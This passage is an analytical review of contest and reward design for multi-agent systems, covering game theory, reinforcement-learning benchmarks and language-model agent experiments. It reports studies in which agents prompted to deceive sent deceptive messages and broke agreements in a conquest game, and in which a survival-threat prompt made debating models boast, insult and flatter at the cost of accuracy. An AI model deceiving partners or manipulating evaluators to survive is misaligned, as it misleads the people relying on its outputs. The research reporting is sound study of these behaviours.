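If the prize is worth 100 points to both teams, they spend the same amount. Setting y = x gives 100 / (4x) = 1, so each spends 25. Each wins half the time and can expect 50 − 25 = 25 points. If both spent only 1, they would still win half the time but could each expect 49 points, so teams that meet repeatedly have a reason to collude by agreeing to spend less.

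Solving the same condition for x gives A's best response:

x = √(V × y) − y

With V = 100, A should spend 16 if B spends 4, 25 if B spends 25, 16 if B spends 64, and nothing if B spends 100. A's best effort first rises with B's and then falls. This is again strategic dependence, and it still doesn't require the teams to meet.

The result holds only if making an effort means giving something up. If it doesn't, each team should do as much as it can, whatever its rival does. In a contest between AI agents, a team might give up energy, tokens, or time that it could have spent earning points elsewhere.

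*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) generalizes the contest with a parameter r. A team that spends effort x against a rival's y wins with probability xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ), so a higher r increases the advantage from a small lead in effort. Two equal teams competing for a prize V each spend r × V / 4, as long as r is at most 2. For a prize of 100, each spends 12.5 when r is 0.5 and 50 when r is 2. In the second case, their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

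Sharing can also drive teams apart, as in the single-field example. *MemeEconomy* (2026) linked the scores of ten language-model agents by penalising those that targeted the same online forum in the same round. The agents that made the fewest harmful choices ranked highest. But harmful choices were also associated with lower scores when agents ran alone, so the ranking doesn't show that the penalty made the agents respond to each other.

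### Why one-sided contests lose intensity

Now suppose the prize is worth 100 to team A but only 25 to team B. The conditions for the two teams are

100y = (x + y)² and 25x = (x + y)²

Together, the conditions imply x = 4y. Substituting this into the first condition gives 100y = 25y², so B spends 4 and A spends 16. Total effort falls from 50 to 20. A wins 80% of the time and can expect 80 − 16 = 64 points, while B can expect 5 − 4 = 1.

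B spends less because it has less to gain. If A kept spending 25, B's best response would be to spend nothing, and A would be spending more than it needed to. So A cuts back too, even though the prize is worth as much to it as before.

*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives a formula for any number of players, which produces the same efforts of 16 and 4. (Its payoff formula leaves out the cost of effort, so it gives 80 and 5 instead of 64 and 1.) Players can also differ in their cost per unit of effort, and only the ratio of this cost to the value of the prize affects how much effort they make. A team that values the prize at 100 but has four times the cost per unit would therefore also make 4 units of effort. A difference in skill between teams thus makes a contest less intense in the same way as a difference in how much they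 value the prize.

With three or more teams, a weak team may drop out. By the same formula, if the prize is worth 100 to each of two teams and 50 or less to a third, and effort is equally burdensome for all three, the third should make no effort. Adding a weak team to an even contest may therefore have no effect on the other two.

One remedy is a handicap, which Lazear and Rosen (1981) proposed in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* for workers whose abilities are known in advance. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, looked for the prize rule that draws the most total effort from two unequal players who compete on several fronts at once. If the prize can depend only on how many fronts each player wins, the organiser should split it unless one player wins by a large enough margin. If the organiser may treat the players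 differently, the best rule gives the weaker one a head start, though in some cases the right head start is zero. These results hold only if a small lead in effort doesn't affect the odds too strongly.

For AI teams, a head start might be extra troops or a shorter route. It can keep both sides trying, but it also makes the results weaker evidence of which team is better.

### Prize gaps and sabotage

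A team can also improve its chance of winning by making its rival perform worse. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) argued that when workers' rewards depend on how they compare with each other, narrower pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm.

The reasoning is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Let the winner receive W and the loser L, and suppose an act of sabotage costs 3 points and raises a team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Sabotage pays if

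0.1 × (W − L) > 3

so it pays only if the gap between the prizes is more than 30. If there are 100 points to give out, sabotage is worthwhile when the winner gets all 100 or when the split is 70–30, but not when it is 60–40.

However, the gap also motivates honest effort. In a Tullock contest with a prize for the loser, both teams receive at least that prize, so they compete only for the gap. Each spends a quarter of it, which is 25 points when the winner takes everything and 5 when the split is 60–40. To discourage sabotage without losing so much effort, it may be better to keep the gap and make teams give up more points if they use sabotage. In the example, any amount above 10 points would stop sabotage even when the winner takes everything.

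Lazear's argument applies only to relative rewards. Sabotage was rare in the Energy Society, but this isn't evidence against his argument, because Hansen and colleagues told the competitive agents to maximise their own energy, not to finish ahead of the others. An agent also gains less from sabotaging a rival when there are many others, because they share most of the benefit, as with tagging in the commons game.

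### Racing to a secret goal

In some races, players need help from the rivals they are trying to beat. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such race, a conquest game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten of these make up four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

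On each turn, a player receives new troops and may attack its neighbours, send up to two troops to rivals, and open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Nothing enforces the deals players make.

There are only two diagonal pairs of regions, so any two players want either exactly the same land or entirely different land. With four players, at least two must want the same land. Two players with different goals can help each other for much of the race, but this becomes dangerous later because each loses if the other finishes first.

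O'Neill and colleagues ran over 1,100 games, including 82 in which a person played against three language models. They then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the person's place. People won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the average model and 44.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models tested. All six have since been overtaken.

People seemed to bargain harder than the models. They accepted deals without a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the models, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The difference was clearer in promises of troops, with people making about 0.06 per deal and the models about 0.38.

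Hard bargaining can't be the whole reason people won more often than the average model. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did, yet it accepted 79.8% of deals without a counteroffer and promised more troops than the average model. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, compared with 70.2% for the average model (p = 0.43) and 77.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro supports the claim in the paper's abstract that people were significantly less reliable than the models.

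The researchers then changed how one player negotiated and measured how often it won from 162 starting positions:

| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one partner | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

This is better evidence that negotiation matters, because the starting positions were the same and only one thing changed at a time. The fall from 22.2% to 12.3% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), although the fall for a single partner could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

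The prompt to deceive raised the share of negotiations in which agents sent deceptive messages from 21.1% to 83.0%, and agents kept fewer of their agreements. The deceivers won 53 of 162 games and the hard bargainers won 50, so the results don't show that deception works better than asking for more. It is also unclear how long either prompt's advantage would last. Each game has four players and only one winner, so if all four received the same prompt, their average win rate could not rise above 25%.

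O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare the race with another prize rule. An interesting follow-up would reward players for every turn they hold their target regions, with the same map and conversations. If alliances then lasted longer, that would be evidence that the race had broken them.

### Debating to survive

A winner-takes-all prize can also hurt agents' performance on a task they would do better by cooperating. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss a problem over several rounds. One version was an ordinary debate. In the survival version, the prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner, whose proposal an evaluator would adopt, and warned that the loser would be removed from the platform. In a third version, a fair judge commented on the quality of the proposals after each round. A separate language model scored the messages for "over-competition",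 which covers boasting, insults, inflammatory language and flattery.

The results for groups of four models were:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Survival | Survival with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Finding facts | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
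| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The survival prompt made the models more combative and their answers worse on all three tasks. The effect was much larger on the two tasks without a single correct answer, perhaps because boasting seems more likely to win when nobody can check who is right. The debates also drifted off topic more often on two of the tasks, but on research questions the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.5%.

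The fair judge calmed the debates, but accuracy halved when the task was to find facts. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the models converge too soon and discouraged the guesses they needed to find the answer.

The survival prompt changed both the prize and the threat of removal, so we can't tell from the experiment which caused the damage. Testing a prompt with a single winner and no threat would help separate the two. The four models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4, are well over a year old, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, anyone who wants teams of language models to compete at useful work should probably reward the quality of the answer directly instead of telling them that only one will survive.

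### Prize rules in the Neural MMO contests

Neural MMO's organisers have tried several prize rules in roughly the same world. The original version, described in *Neural MMO* (2019), gave agents 1 point for each step they stayed alive and no other reward. Agents competed because food and water were limited.

The first public contest, in 2021, rewarded achievements instead. According to AIcrowd, which hosted it, entrants earned 4, 10 or 25 points for the hardest level they completed in each task category. In the team round, an achievement by any member counted for the whole team.

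A 2022 contest between 16 teams of eight used a similar rule. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists its four tasks, each worth up to 21 points: exploring, building up foraging skills, acquiring equipment and defeating other players. A team could earn 63 of the 84 points without defeating anyone, and it earned no further points for defeating opponents after the sixth. Teams could therefore choose how much to interact. Of four entries with almost the same score, one relied mainly on killing rivals and another on foraging and equipment.

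The team with the most points won each match, but the organisers ranked entries by a skill rating that accounted for their opponents. An average score can mislead, since an entry that beats weak teams by a wide margin and does badly against strong ones may have the same average as one that does fairly well against every team.

For the next contest, later in 2022, the organisers dropped the tasks. Liu, Suarez and colleagues (2023), in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*, explain that exact task definitions and an unbalanced combat system had limited how much interesting behaviour emerged. Under the new rule, a team earned half a point for each rival agent it finished off, plus points for how long its last member survived. The longest-surviving team got 10 points, the next got 6, then 5, 4 and so on, so moving from second place to first was worth as much as eight kills.

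Most entrants concluded that survival mattered most and avoided fights. The winner, realikun, fought aggressively. Liu and colleagues think this worked because a deadly fog shrank the map until teams had to fight, and by then the cautious teams were weaker. If so, aggression worked partly because the other teams were cautious. But realikun may also have been better in other ways, and a single winner is weak evidence about the prize rule.

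The 2023 contest went back to using tasks but gave each agent its own. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that entries were scored by the proportion of tasks their agents completed, with no credit for teamwork. Both winning entries removed the actions for giving away items and gold, since doing so earned no points.

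Strong agents seem to have held each other back, even though most had no task that required it. The top entry completed 17.09% of its tasks when copies of it controlled all 128 agents, but 25.21% when it shared the world with other entries, most of them weaker. The organisers attribute the difference to strong opponents getting in the way. The two tests also used different maps, but easier maps should have helped every entry, and the organisers' own basic agent improved only from 5.98% to 6.39%.

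## Dividing rewards within a team

A prize rule determines what a team earns, but each agent in the team learns from its own reward. The designer therefore also has to decide how to split the team's earnings among its members.

With individual rewards, each agent keeps what it earns. With pooled rewards, teammates share everything equally. A mixed reward combines the two, and can also include what agents outside the team earn. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, use this formula:

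agent's reward = ψ × its own earnings + φ × its team's average + ω × the average of all agents

The three weights add up to 1. A positive ω rewards an agent when a rival succeeds, whereas scoring by margin penalizes the agent.

### Free riding

An agent free rides when it benefits from others' work without doing its share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can either pick one apple or do a chore that lets its teammates pick g more. The team has n members, and ω is zero. Picking the apple earns the agent ψ + φ/n, and doing the chore earns it φ × g/n. The chore is worthwhile when

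φ × (g − 1) > ψ × n

When g is 3, a member of a two-agent team should do the chore if ψ is below 1/2. In a team of six, ψ must be below 1/4, because the extra apples are averaged over more agents.

Sharing the orchard with a rival makes free riding more tempting. If the rival takes half of the extra apples, ψ must be below 1/5 even in a team of two. Pooling rewards removes the conflict between teammates, but it can also make tagging rivals worthwhile, as in the commons game.

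### Arena's five reward schemes

Arena is a platform with 35 games and tools for building more. Song, Wojcicki and colleagues (2020), in *Arena*, define five reward schemes by whose behaviour can change whose reward:

- **Non-learnable:** nothing an agent does changes its own reward.
- **Isolated:** an agent's reward depends on its own behaviour and never on anyone else's.
- **Competitive:** no agent can change the total reward, so any gain comes at others' expense.
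- **Collaborative:** no agent gains at another's expense, and at least two agents have a common interest.
- **Mixed:** any other case.

A designer arranges the agents in a "social tree" and chooses a reward scheme for each level. In one example, four robot ants form two teams, and each team pushes a box towards a target. Each ant's reward is a weighted sum of three parts: an isolated reward for moving well, a collaborative reward for how far its team's box moves, and a competitive reward based on which box arrives first. The isolated reward helps the ants learn to walk, which they could hardly learn from wins and losses alone.

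Teams under the competitive scheme may have no reason to affect each other, as in the earlier example of two teams that dig in separate caves and score by margin.

### Partial sharing in Cleanup

Radke, Larson and Brecht tested 21 combinations of weights in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick and nothing for cleaning. Six agents played in three teams of two. The results for four of the combinations were:

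| Own / team / everyone | Usual division of labour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | Four clean, two pick | 230.3 |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | Two clean, four pick | 305.5 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | Fewer than two clean full-time | 249.8 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | Two clean, four pick | 299.4 |

Agents that kept all their own earnings did worst, because too few of them cleaned. Sharing everything among all six agents prevented free riding, but it wasn't the best rule either. Too many agents cleaned, probably because picking an extra apple raised an agent's reward by only 1/6 of a point. With a weight of 0.2 on its own earnings, the same apple was worth 0.2 + 0.8/6, or 1/3 of a point, so the benefit of picking was easier to learn.

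When teammates shared rewards, some of the free riding shifted from individual agents to whole teams. With three teams of two, when agents gave most weight to their team's average reward, two teams usually had one cleaner and one picker each, while both members of the third team picked apples. Six agents do best with two cleaners, so at least one of the three teams has no cleaner. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, found the same pattern with fully pooled team rewards. Two teams of three did about as well overall as three teams of two, and their earnings were more equal.

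These teams shared an orchard but didn't compete to finish ahead. If each team's score had been its margin over the other, and both had picked equal shares of the apples, neither would have had a reason to clean, just as neither would have had a reason to let apples regrow in the commons game.

### Crediting the right agent

Pooled rewards also make it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. In Capture the Flag, a player who guards the base and one who wanders off earn the same pooled reward when a teammate captures a flag.

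In a larger team, an agent needs more experience to detect the effect of its own choice on the team's total. If teammates' earnings vary independently, the variance they add to the total grows roughly in proportion to n − 1, where n is the size of the team. An agent in a team of five therefore needs about four times as much experience as an agent in a team of two, and one in a team of eleven needs about ten times as much.

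Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, prove that an equally shared reward carries less information about the members' actions as the team grows. They also show that having some teammates can help. An agent that cleans a river alone gets no immediate reward, but if a teammate is picking apples at the same time, the cleaner gets a share of the reward at once and can learn that cleaning is useful.

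In a simple game where agents had to visit one place to make a reward available at another, a lone agent earned 25.2% of the maximum possible reward, and a team of two earned 66.5%. In Cleanup and a version of Neural MMO, teams of two to four generally did best. When six agents formed one team in Cleanup, three became cleaners, but two of those mostly cleaned the same stretch of river.

Credit assignment may not be the only reason that large teams did worse. The researchers added agents to Cleanup without changing the game, so larger teams may also have had fewer apples per agent. The duplicated cleaning and the more random actions of agents in larger teams are better evidence of a learning problem.

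One solution is to change the mix during training. OpenAI's system for the five-player video game Dota 2 used a weight called "team spirit", τ:

agent's reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the aim was for teammates to share rewards fully, with the sharing parameter τ equal to 1. A lower τ early in training gave agents clearer feedback while they learned to fight individually.

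### Paying language models to help

Language-model agents usually don't learn from reward during a match, but how a designer rewards them can still affect whether they help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents gave up nothing by sharing a piece. Their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue, but each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it completed.

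A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for information, sharing it and submitting its work. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79% as many, and groups of o3 agents only 17%. When the system automatically answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the work. In its private notes, o3 often described information as something to bargain with.

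The researchers then gave agents a bonus for each piece they shared, worth 10% of the value of a completed task. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100. Telling agents exactly when to ask, share and submit raised o3's output by 83%. Claude Sonnet 4, which already cooperated well, did slightly worse with the bonus. A bonus for a specific helpful act avoids the credit assignment problem because it goes directly to the agent that helped.

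Yadav and colleagues also automated the requests, to test whether agents would share when asked. o3-mini reached only 17% with automated requests, compared with 50% when it made its own, even though it had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version. The automated requests may have overwhelmed it, so the test is less reliable than it seems. Newer models have replaced all eight that the researchers tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

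### Whether a rival makes teammates cooperate

Research on people gives some support to the idea that a common enemy unites a group. In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys into two groups at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. When the groups competed for prizes, they became hostile to each other and more united internally. Later, tasks that required both groups to work together reduced the hostility. But the study had no comparison group without a rival, and the staff arranged events to create friction. In a similar camp the year before, the researchers had intended the boys to turn against each other, but they did not.

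The psychologist Gary Bornstein studied the question with more controlled games. In his intergroup prisoner's dilemma, each player could give up money to help their own team at the rival team's expense. People contributed more in this game than in a comparable game with only one group. But the two teams' contributions cancelled each other out, so the extra cooperation within teams left everyone worse off. In a later version, players could also help their team without harming the other, and most preferred to do that, so helping teammates doesn't require a wish to hurt a rival.

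Reinforcement learners can cooperate within teams without any contest between them. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams*, Radke and colleagues paired 30 agents at random for rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating cost an agent c and gave its partner b, and teammates pooled their rewards. If agents couldn't tell whether a partner was a teammate, cooperating would pay when the chance of meeting one was at least

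2c / (b + c)

With c = 1 and b = 5, this is 1/3. With five teams of six, the actual chance was only 1/5. But agents could see which team their partner belonged to, so the best plan was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. They did this when b was 2, but when b was 5 they learned to cooperate with outsiders too. Pooling may have made the small gain from defecting hard to detect, in which case agents that learn better might stop cooperating with outsiders.

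#### Tonini and Galke's tournament

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a theory that people cooperate most when they interact repeatedly and also belong to competing groups. Six copies of a language model played a prisoner's dilemma in which the moves had neutral names. If both players cooperated, they earned 3 points each, and if both defected, they earned 1 each. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Each match could last several rounds, and either player could end it early. Every five rounds, the model wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it.

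There were three versions of the tournament:

- **Repeated play:** all six players met each other, in 15 matches. The prompt told each to get the highest personal score.
- **Group competition:** two teams of three met in nine matches, all between rivals. The prompt told each player to get the highest group score.
- **Both:** the two teams remained, but everyone played everyone, including teammates. The prompt told each player to get the highest group and personal score.

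The researchers ran each version five times with each of three small models. "First moves" are the opening moves of matches, when players didn't know their opponent's identity or team.

| Model | Cooperative moves | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | All | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B | First | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | All | 21% | 13% | 43% |
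| Phi-4 reasoning | First | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | All | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito 14B | First | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the tournament combined repeated play with group competition, but Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone, when all its opponents were rivals. Cogito also answered questions about the game less accurately than the other two. Tonini and Galke suggest that it didn't understand the game well enough to play strategically.

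#### The rival or the prompt

Hansen and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that competition between groups is essential for maintaining cooperation among language-model agents. The results don't establish this, because the prompts changed both the players' goal and whether they had a rival.

A player that wants its group to score highly should cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. If the teammate cooperates, cooperating gives the pair 6 points instead of 5. If the teammate defects, cooperating gives the pair 5 points instead of 2. This goal is therefore enough to explain cooperation between teammates, with or without a rival.

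The versions also differed in who played whom. Teammates never met under group competition, but they played 6 of the 15 matches in the combined version. If Phi-4 still cooperated with rivals 13% of the time and with teammates 88% of the time, and all matches were equally long, its overall rate would be 43%, which is what the researchers found. They do report that players cooperated more with teammates than with rivals, especially with Phi-4 as the model.

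The first moves look like stronger evidence, since players didn't know whether they faced a teammate. But in the combined version, two of each player's five opponents were teammates. Let q be the proportion of opponents who cooperate on the first move. Cooperating raises the group's total by 3 − 2q on average against a teammate and lowers it by 1 + q against a rival. A player that cares only about its group's total in that round should cooperate when

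0.4 × (3 − 2q) > 0.6 × (1 + q)

This is true if q is below about 43%. Some cooperation with strangers therefore makes sense under the group goal, even if the rival has no psychological effect. A match may also last several rounds, so a player may cooperate on the first move to encourage the opponent to do the same.

The first-move results are also less certain than they appear. The 95% confidence intervals for repeated play and the combined version are each about as wide as they would be for 150 independent moves, but those moves came from only five tournaments, in which players remembered earlier matches.

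A better experiment would keep all 15 matches and change one thing at a time. One version could give players team names but personal goals, to test the effect of mentioning teams. Another could give them a group goal with a fixed target, so the other team's score wouldn't matter. A third could tell them to beat the other team. If teammates cooperated more in the third version than in the second, rivalry would be the likely cause.

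Three small models are also a narrow basis for a general claim. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% among 25 models. Over four generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. A team's behaviour may therefore change when its designer updates the model, even if the rewards and the rival stay the same.

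### Science teams with one budget

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) studied teams with a common goal and no rival. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to prepare data, build a model, evaluate it and write a report. All four shared one token budget. The researchers tested 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in 17,388 runs.

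The teams interacted mostly by reading and writing artifacts, such as a description of the dataset or an evaluation report. They rarely sent each other messages or asked for more work.

The same models also played six economic games, and Kumar and colleagues tested whether their behaviour in the games predicted the quality of their reports. After controlling for size and several measures of ability, they found these associations:

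| More of this in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Giving to one's own group | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Giving to avert a shared loss | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Taking from a common pool | Lower | Higher | Unclear |
| Taking from a common pool when players can punish each other | Higher | Lower | Higher |
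| Withdrawing from a shared pool to improve one's own work | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Behaviour in the games predicted performance, but more cooperative models didn't consistently write better reports. For example, models that gave more to their own group wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Only behaviour in the last game predicted all three measures in the same direction, and that result is hard to interpret. Players in that game pay for what they withdraw, and the group does best when each withdraws 6 units out of a possible 10. Withdrawing less isn't always more cooperative, because taking all 10 is wasteful but taking nothing is free riding.

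The associations are probably less certain than the paper's statistics imply. Each model has only one average score per game, so there are really 41 cases to compare. The main analysis uses 3,473 combinations of model and conditions and doesn't account for other differences between models that affect all of a model's reports.

The budget may also have been too large to make the teams compete for it. At the study's prices, a run with the median number of input and output tokens would cost about 15 cents, and the smallest budget was 50 cents. Larger budgets had no clear effect on any of the three measures. For most models, one team's spending therefore probably left enough for the others, so the study provides little evidence about how teams would share a budget too small for all of them.

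## Training rivals, and what to do when they avoid each other, stall or collude

Two teams may never engage with each other, even when the contest gives them good reason to. Agents that learn from reward have to discover by trial and error that raiding, blocking or trading earns points, and their first attempts usually lose points.

Suppose a team loses 2 points each time it attempts a raid and gains 10 if the raid succeeds. Raiding raises a team's average score if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time loses 1.5 points per raid on average, so training makes it raid less often, and it then gets too little practice to improve.

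When a team stops raiding, its rival gains nothing from posting guards, so it stops posting them. Raids would then be easy, but if both teams have given up trying them, neither finds out. Each team has learned a good response to a passive rival, and more training of the same kind may change nothing.

### Choosing opponents

Self-play needs no hand-written opponents and keeps the opposition close to the learner's own level. But the learner faces only tactics that it or its copies already use. If its copies are all passive, it gets no practice against attacks, and if they all share one tactic, it may learn to counter only that one, as TactiCrafter did in Dash & Dine.

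Training also depends on which version of its opponent an agent faces. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated four-legged and human-like bodies to race, wrestle and take penalty kicks. When agents trained against the latest version of their opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing a random older version for each game made training more stable and the policies more robust.

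An agent's older versions may share its habits. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Oh, Rho and colleagues therefore used different rewards to train aggressive, balanced and defensive agents for duels in the game Blade & Soul. All three drew opponents from a shared pool. At first, 80% of the opponents were recent versions, which helped the agents adapt quickly. That share fell to 10% during training so that the agents didn't forget how to beat older tactics. The agents won 62% of their games against five professional players, and the paper reports that the mixed pool worked better than plain self-play.

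A varied pool of agents can become less varied during training. In *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) mixed five learning agents with three scripted ones. If a learner won less than 45% of its games, the system could replace it with a copy of another learner, which raises the average skill but may leave fewer styles. The system was also meant to favour strong opponents, but it hardly does so, because the chance of choosing an opponent is proportional to e^w, where w is that opponent's expected win rate. Since w is between 0 and 1, an opponent expected to win every game is only about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one expected to lose every game.

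Scripted opponents are useful when learners have become passive, because a scripted raider keeps raiding however badly it does. They also take little compute to run and make it easy to test a single skill. But a script makes predictable mistakes, so learners often find a trick that works only against that script. A sensible compromise is to start with scripted opponents, move on to a pool of older agents and agents trained with different rewards, and keep some opponents out of training.

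### Testing with unfamiliar partners and rivals

Melting Pot, whose Territory and King of the Hill games came up earlier, provides a general method for testing agents against held-out opponents. Leibo and colleagues separate the "substrate" (the map and its rules) from the "background population" (the other players). Agents can train on the substrate for as long as their designers like, but they meet the background population only in tests.

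Most tests mix trained agents with strangers, either in resident mode, where the trained agents are the majority, or in visitor mode, where the strangers are the majority and the trained agents have to fit in with their habits. Another test fills every place with copies of one agent to find out what happens if everyone behaves as it does. In a chemistry game, some agents that did well in other tests did badly in this one, because each had learned a specialised job and relied on others to do the rest.

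In Capture the Flag and King of the Hill, some tests keep the trained team together against unfamiliar opponents, while others give agents unfamiliar teammates. This lets a designer tell whether agents work poorly with teammates or respond poorly to rivals.

Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent for a billion steps per game, in selfish versions and in "prosocial" versions that shared rewards. In two coordination games, two of the three kinds scored about as well in training whether they were selfish or prosocial, but in the tests the prosocial versions scored closer to random play than the selfish ones did. The prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so unfamiliar defectors could exploit them.

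The researchers also trained some agents directly against the test opponents, expecting these agents to score about as high as possible. But in King of the Hill, they sometimes did worse than agents trained through self-play, because the test opponents were too strong to learn from.

In team contests, Melting Pot's main score penalises teams with fixed roles because each test agent is chosen independently from the trained group.

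#### Rock, paper and scissors on a map

In RPS Arena, five individual players collect rocks, papers and scissors from a map and can tag each other to compare what they hold. A player with mostly paper beats one with mostly rock, and the loser reappears elsewhere and can't move for 50 steps. Players can't see each other's collections, so it helps to watch where rivals go and which items are missing from the map.

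In *OPtions as REsponses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) made held-out competitors by training 14 agents together. Twelve were each assigned one of three item types, with four agents per type. They earned an extra 10 points for each item of their own type and lost 5 for each item of another. The other two received only the ordinary reward. A designer could do the same in the farm, raid and guard game by giving some agents extra reward for raiding and others for guarding, then using them as test opponents.

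All the learning methods could beat the specialists after training against them. After self-play alone, two standard methods scored barely above chance against the same specialists. Those two methods could learn the right responses, but they hadn't learned them through self-play.

The researchers' own method, OPRE, did best. It learns one policy for guessing what rivals hold and others for responding to each possibility. After self-play, it won nearly as many confrontations as it did after training against the specialists, but it earned much less from them, a difference that win counts alone would not show. A player holding only paper earns 100 points from a player holding only rock. With half paper, a quarter rock and a quarter scissors, it still wins but earns 25. In self-play, OPRE had learned to hedge by holding a mix of items, because its rivals were harder to predict than the specialists.

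#### The Concordia contest

Language-model agents can also overfit to familiar situations, even if nobody retrains the model. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest with entries from 25 teams of developers. Every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the developers wrote the code around it for memory, planning and calculation. The agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes, negotiated alliances between villages, chose pubs with friends and played mini-games on a reality show.

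Developers could practise on public scenarios, but the final tests used 14 hidden ones with resident and visitor modes. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

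Several developers found that their agents had done much better on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting, which is plausible because developers can adjust prompts and code to suit the examples they have. The low scores are weak evidence about current agents, because Gemma 2 was small even for its time and sometimes produced irrelevant text. The gap between public and hidden scenarios is the more lasting finding, so a designer who improves agents' prompts after each match should reserve some rivals and scenarios for testing.

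### Avoidance in a bomb game

In Pommerman, two teams of two start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board. Agents can clear wooden walls and kill opponents only with bombs. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it, and the blast can kill that agent too. If both teams still have a member after 800 steps, the game is a draw.

Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018), who introduced the game *Pommerman*, warn that agents may learn to stay alive by never using bombs. Two standard learning algorithms played successfully against the game's scripted opponent only with both extra rewards and very large batches of experience.

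In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated that an agent that places a bomb on a typical starting board and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of killing itself. If it needs eight bombs to reach an opponent, its chance of surviving them all is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, and it then still has to win the fight.

The researchers then trained agents against opponents that never moved. After five days the agents had not won any games, even though they earned small rewards for exploring, collecting items and destroying walls. The researchers then added a program that blocked moves leading to certain death. With this program, the same algorithm learned the task, and its team won about 70% of games against the scripted opponents, which it had never faced in training. The program worked by making early attempts safer, without increasing the reward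 for attacking.

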